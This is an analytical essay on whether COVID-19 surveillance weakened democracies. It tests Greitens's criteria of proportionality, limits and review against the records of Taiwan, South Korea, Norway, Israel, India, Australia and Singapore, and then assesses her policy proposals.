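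Others whose work is included in Sorsa and Kivikoski's review reached similar conclusions. Thomson and Ip saw "unmistakable regressions into authoritarianism" in governments' use of public health powers. Grogan found that many pandemic rules were unclear, arbitrarily applied and of doubtful legality.

*The value conflict between freedom and security* (Saam, Friedrich and Engelhardt, 2022) compared 20 democracies with 20 autocracies from February to June 2020. On average, pandemic restrictions were about equally strict in both groups. Restrictions tended to be looser where more people valued freedom over security, but only among the autocracies. Saam and colleagues concluded that democratic governments had not responded to their citizens' preference for freedom.

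This is good evidence that liberal democracies restricted freedom heavily, but weaker evidence that they became less democratic. Saam and colleagues used an index of measures such as school closures and limits on movement. The index did not distinguish a lockdown that parliament could end from one that a ruler imposed by decree. They also suggest that constitutions and courts constrained democratic governments more than public opinion did, a finding Greitens would probably welcome.

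Part of the dispute is about standards. V-Dem accepts a restriction if it is proportionate, necessary and non-discriminatory, while a critic may regard a stay-at-home order or a compulsory QR code as illiberal in itself. Greitens's distinction between liberal rights and democratic accountability means both sides can be right about 2020, when liberal rights shrank in most democracies but accountability survived in most of them.

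Anisin's "metamorphosis" is a stronger claim because it implies a change that outlives the emergency. To test it, researchers would need to record which countries made tracking compulsory, who could see the data, whether the police used it, and whether officials deleted it. They would then compare privacy and civil liberties several years later with the trend before 2020. The evidence would favor Greitens's view if established democracies gave up the new powers and their rights recovered, and Anisin's if many kept the powers or turned them against critics despite strong courts.

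Kneuer and Wurster found that democracies lifted many of their restrictions fairly quickly, which gives Greitens's argument some support. But a government can keep a database without the public noticing, whereas everyone can see when a lockdown ends.

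## The safeguards and how they held up

Because a database can outlive an emergency unnoticed, a great deal depends on the rules around it. In *Surveillance, Security, and Liberal Democracy in the Post-COVID World*, Greitens argues that successful democratic responses generally met three criteria:

- The measures were necessary and proportionate.
- They had limits in time and scope, covering both how long officials could keep the data and who could see it.
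- They were subject to democratic review and accountability.

She drew these criteria from democracies she already judged successful, mainly Taiwan and South Korea, rather than setting them out in advance and checking a sample of countries against them.

Greitens judged whether surveillance was proportionate by comparing it with the alternatives. Tracking people in quarantine invades their privacy, but a lockdown or a large outbreak restricts everyone's movement, work and assembly. Long periods of tracking could therefore be proportionate if the law defined who posed a risk to others and officials tracked only those people. She also examined whether executives had abused surveillance to target their political opponents, and found that democracies had generally avoided this.

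Some governments gave people rights in return. South Korea had to notify anyone it placed under surveillance. It could order people to take a test, but the same law gave them a right to diagnosis and treatment at the state's expense. Taiwan compensated people for time spent in quarantine. Greitens did not make such rights a fourth criterion, and she noted that public and policy debate had focused less on them than on how to avoid violations.

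Afroogh, Esmalian and colleagues (2021) proposed limits similar to Greitens's in *Tracing app technology*, which reviewed 97 papers and listed ten principles for contact-tracing apps, including temporary use, minimal data and independent oversight. Two of the other principles are not among Greitens's criteria. They are that use should be voluntary and that governments should test whether an app works before deploying it widely. The compulsory tracking in Taiwan and South Korea would fail the first. The second is still relevant to her criteria, since a tool that doesn't work can hardly be necessary.

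### Taiwan, South Korea and Norway in 2020

Taiwan linked insurance records to travel data. It also searched health records from the weeks before the outbreak became public, looking for people who had reported respiratory illness other than flu. It monitored people in quarantine through government-issued phones. The rules required officials to delete personal data after the 14-day quarantine, and the government promised to erase the whole monitoring system after the pandemic and audit the result. The underlying law dated from the 2003 SARS outbreak and provided for review by courts and the legislature. President Tsai Ing-wen chose to work within it rather than invoke emergency powers.

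South Korea rewrote its infectious-disease law after an outbreak of Middle East Respiratory Syndrome (MERS) in 2015. The new law let health officials collect phone locations, card payments and camera footage without a warrant or consent, and nobody could opt out. People in quarantine had to install an app that recorded their location, sometimes dozens of times a day. Only a few officials could use the central data platform, which logged their activity, and the law required them to delete personal data once the "relevant tasks" were complete.

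However, officials began using the quarantine app before an amendment in March 2020 clearly authorized it. Until then, they relied on users tapping a consent button. Travellers who refused could be denied entry to the country, so it is doubtful that this consent was meaningful.

South Korea also published the movements of infected people. The early notices left out names but often gave a person's age, sex and neighbourhood or job, and the public identified and ridiculed some of the people described. On 9 March 2020 the National Human Rights Commission recommended listing places instead of individual itineraries. Five days later the disease control agency issued its first guidelines on the notices, limiting what local governments could publish.

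Greitens fairly cites this as an example of democratic review, but fixing the problem took several more rounds of changes. In May an outbreak began in nightclubs in Itaewon, a Seoul district with a gay nightlife scene. Many visitors had left false contact details because they feared being publicly identified, and investigators reached only 2,032 of 4,961 people by phone. Seoul introduced anonymous testing, the agency tightened its guidelines further in June, and in September the legislature barred officials from publishing patients' age and sex.

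More than 1.4 million of Norway's roughly 5.5 million people downloaded its voluntary tracking app. After Amnesty International identified privacy problems and Norway's data protection authority warned that it intended to ban the app's data processing, the government suspended the app and deleted its data. Review worked quickly, but a country with strong privacy law had still released an app that its own regulator found unacceptable.

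### Deletion and the courts

In February 2022, South Korea stopped requiring people to check in at restaurants and other venues by QR code or phone call. Its privacy regulator then inspected the companies and the public agency that held the check-in data. Kang, in *PIPC Confirms Destruction of All 5.7 Billion QR Code and Safe Call*, reported that they had destroyed all 5.7 billion records. Compliance was worse for handwritten visitor logs, which inspectors still found at 127 of the 600 venues they visited.

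The same inspection found that investigators had used about 20 million of the 4.2 billion QR records, or 0.47 percent. This gives a rough idea of proportionality, because it shows how many uninvolved people such a system records for each useful entry. A low rate doesn't prove that the collection was excessive, since nobody knows in advance which restaurant an infected person will visit.

After the Itaewon outbreak, Seoul texted 10,000 people whose phone data placed them in the area and urged them to get tested. Asia Economy reported that the privacy regulator had confirmed that this data had been destroyed too.

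In June 2020, WESA's *South Korea Holds Onto Patient Data From Prior Coronavirus, Worrying Privacy Groups* reported that the government was permanently keeping data on people infected with MERS in 2015, although the country's privacy law required it to delete such data without delay. Greitens's article, published five months later, cites South Korea's deletion rule as a safeguard but doesn't mention the MERS data. The regulator's 2022 confirmation covered check-in records, not patients' files, so it doesn't show whether the government handled COVID-19 patients' data any better.

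On 25 April 2024 the Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to the collection of names, addresses, phone numbers and location data from people who had spent more than 30 minutes in Itaewon. According to Covid and Constitutionalism's *South Korea*, an entry in a database of pandemic rulings, the court held that the measure served an important public interest and met constitutional standards. In 2018 the court had ruled against prosecutors who collected the identities of everyone whose phone had connected to a particular mast. It seems to have ruled differently on Itaewon because the search had a different purpose. The Itaewon ruling came almost four years after the outbreak, so a decision against the collection would have come too late to prevent it.

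It is less clear whether Taiwan kept its promise to erase the quarantine monitoring system and audit the deletion. Courts and legislators have instead examined the health insurance database that the system drew on. The dispute over that database began well before the pandemic, as The Diplomat's *How Asia's Digital Governance Beacon Balances Data Privacy and the Public Good* (2022) recounts. Citizens asked the insurance administration not to share their records with researchers, and it refused. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights sued in 2012, lost in an administrative court in 2017, and then challenged the data protection law itself.

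On 12 August 2022 the Constitutional Court gave the Taiwan Association for Human Rights a partial victory. It accepted that the government and academic institutions could use the records for research, but found it unconstitutional that there was no independent supervision and no right to opt out. It gave the government three years to change the law. In *Constitutional Court Rules on National Health Insurance Case*, the association welcomed the opt-out but called the rest of the judgment "unfounded".

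The legislature missed the deadline. Taipei Times (2025) reported in August that the insurance administration had issued interim guidelines so that people could opt out anyway. Legislators passed the new law on 2 December 2025. A December report in Taipei Times (2025) said that people have 30 days to object once the law takes effect, and that those who don't respond are treated as consenting but can still opt out later. A commentary in Taipei Times (2025) criticized the law for making participation in research the default.

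The 2022 ruling concerned research, not quarantine, so it does not show that Taiwan's pandemic tracking was unlawful. But it means that a database central to Greitens's best example lacked independent supervision while she was writing. The court corrected this, as her argument would predict, but only thirteen years after the first lawsuit.

### When the police wanted the data

The best evidence against reading Greitens's argument as reassuring comes from a December 2022 Associated Press investigation of Israel, India and Australia, because all three have elections and independent courts. Burke and colleagues reported that the Israeli government had its domestic security agency, the Shin Bet, trace contacts with phone surveillance technology the agency had previously used on militants in the Palestinian territories. In May 2021, during violence around the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, the agency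 used the same technology to send threatening texts to people it suspected of taking part. Civil rights lawyers estimated that hundreds of Arab residents received one, including some who only lived or worked nearby.

The Shin Bet had the technology before the pandemic and kept it afterwards, so a rule about deleting health data would not have prevented this. The reviews that took place gave little protection. Israel's attorney general upheld the continued use of the technology in February 2022 while admitting that some texts had gone to the wrong people. The Supreme Court was still considering the matter that December.

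Police enforcing mask rules in Hyderabad, India, took people's photos on tablets that could compare faces with a database of criminals. S. Q. Masood, an activist whom officers photographed in a mostly Muslim area, sued to find out why. The police denied running his picture through facial recognition. India had no data protection law at the time, so a court case was one of the few ways to get an answer. India is also a poor example of a democracy with strong safeguards because V-Dem recorded major violations there.

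Australia is a harder case for Greitens because few people would question that it is a democracy. In December 2020 a gunman killed Nick Martin, the head of a biker gang, at a speedway in Perth. Spectators had checked in with a health app, and police obtained the names, phone numbers and arrival times of 2,439 of them. Mark McGowan, the premier of Western Australia, had promised on Facebook that only contact tracers would have access to such data.

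Collecting the check-ins for contact tracing was proportionate, but handing them to the police was much harder to justify. Murder is serious, and detectives would normally want to know who was at the scene. But the list covered thousands of people whom nobody suspected. The police eventually solved the case with footprints, phone tracking and a confession, so they did not need the records, though detectives could not have known that when they asked for them.

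The limit on scope failed outright. McGowan's promise was a political assurance, and no statute at the time stopped the police from demanding the records. A deletion deadline would not have solved the problem, because police can ask for data before it is deleted.

Democratic review worked, but it came late. Police in Queensland and Victoria had also sought check-in data for investigations, and legislators in both states later tightened the rules on access. Western Australia's parliament banned such access in June 2021. These laws protected people in later cases but could not undo the Perth police's earlier access to the data.

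Australia's national app, COVIDSafe, raises the question of necessity more directly, because it found only two infections that contact tracers would otherwise have missed. Intelligence agencies "incidentally" collected some of its data, although an official inspector found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. A new government cancelled the app in August 2022.

Governments could also buy data instead of collecting it themselves. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention bought location data covering at least 20 million devices from a commercial broker. The agency said the data was aggregated and anonymous, but the contract provided for a device identifier, which typically links records to an individual phone. Greitens's criteria focus on what governments collect under public health law, so they are hard to apply to purchases like this one.

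Singapore, where one party has dominated politics since independence, faced almost the same problem as Perth. Ministers had assured the public that only contact tracers would use data from the TraceTogether app. In January 2021 the government told parliament that the police could obtain it under ordinary criminal procedure law, and it emerged that they had already used it in a murder investigation. The following month, after a public outcry, parliament restricted police access to investigations of seven categories of serious crime.

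So governments outside consolidated democracies can also correct course quickly under public pressure. But Western Australia barred police from its check-in data, while Singapore passed a law allowing narrower access. Neither case resembles Henan, where officials used false red codes to stop protesters.

### Would the safeguards last?

Critics of emergency surveillance worry that governments get used to it. In *Crisis management, surveillance, and digital ethics in the COVID‐19 era*, Boersma, Büscher and Fonio (2022) expected that pandemic measures "will not evaporate after the crisis" and wrote that major crises can make mass surveillance seem normal. South Korea's destruction of its check-in records is a substantial counterexample. The Shin Bet's texts support the worry, because Israelis had spent a year getting used to the agency tracking their phones.

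*Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats* looks at how earlier governments handled the problem. For about three centuries, Stasavage writes, the Roman Republic appointed temporary dictators with authority over one specific matter, and they stepped down once they had dealt with it. Modern emergency powers have a worse record. Germany's Weimar constitution let the president rule by decree, and presidents used the power so often during the economic crisis that it came to seem ordinary. Hitler then used it to become a dictator by constitutional means.

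Stasavage cites Greitens's three criteria to argue that the special tracing powers in Taiwan and South Korea were closer to the emergency powers of early Rome. But Stasavage prefers building the capacity to prevent disasters, which would avoid emergency powers altogether, and uses the same two countries as examples. Both readings are defensible, since both governments had written the powers into ordinary law before the virus arrived. That is good for legality, but it changes what entrenchment means, because a state that prepares for the next epidemic by linking its databases has a permanent ability to track people, even if it deletes everything it collected in the last one.

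Greitens's choice of cases is a more basic weakness. If Taiwan and South Korea both had safeguards and both stayed democratic, the safeguards may have protected democracy, or strong democracies may be more likely to adopt safeguards. Australia offers a little evidence on this, since it broke its assurances about check-in data and its elections and courts carried on as before. The safeguards may therefore do more to protect privacy than democracy, at least where democracy is already secure.

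Greitens pointed out that low infection numbers had reduced the pressure on leaders to adopt harsher measures. South Korea's numbers stayed low for a long time, with about 253,000 recorded cases, or 0.49 percent of its population, by September 2021. When cases surged, the government relaxed its surveillance, suspending mandatory check-ins in February 2022, the same week that new cases first passed 100,000 a day. Most people had been vaccinated by then and tracing so many contacts was no longer practical, so the surge only partly tested the government's restraint, but it did not push South Korea towards permanent tracking.

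The later record gives reasonable support to her view that courts, legislators and civil society can correct abuses, as they did in Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia. They acted fastest when the public could see the problem, as with South Korea's published itineraries, and most slowly over Taiwan's insurance database, which few people had reason to think about.

### Greitens's policy proposals

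Greitens recommended that the United States and other countries focus on the handful of weak democracies where the risk of backsliding seemed greatest. Foreign aid and training could help them write legal safeguards for surveillance and emergency measures generally. She also wanted the United States to promote democratic ways of handling the pandemic, partly through international organizations, so that China's model would not be the only one backed by a major power. She urged governments to act before democratic erosion set in, because it tends to be gradual and hard to reverse.

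The legal advice looks sound, and the Perth case suggests that established democracies needed it too. A short statute passed before the app launched could have kept the police out of the check-in data. Early action is harder politically. Stasavage cites American research finding that voters reward politicians for disaster relief but not for disaster prevention, and there is little reason to expect voters to reward them any more for preventing democratic decline in another country.

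Since 2025 the United States has given up much of its ability to carry out these proposals. The Trump administration cancelled most of the US Agency for International Development's programmes and closed the agency in July 2025, moving what remained to the State Department. In January 2026 the country left the World Health Organization, the most obvious forum for sharing lessons about epidemics. Other democracies would now have to do most of the work Greitens proposed, though this does not show that her advice was wrong. South Korea can present its experience at the World Health Organization, but China's objections keep Taiwan out of the organization.
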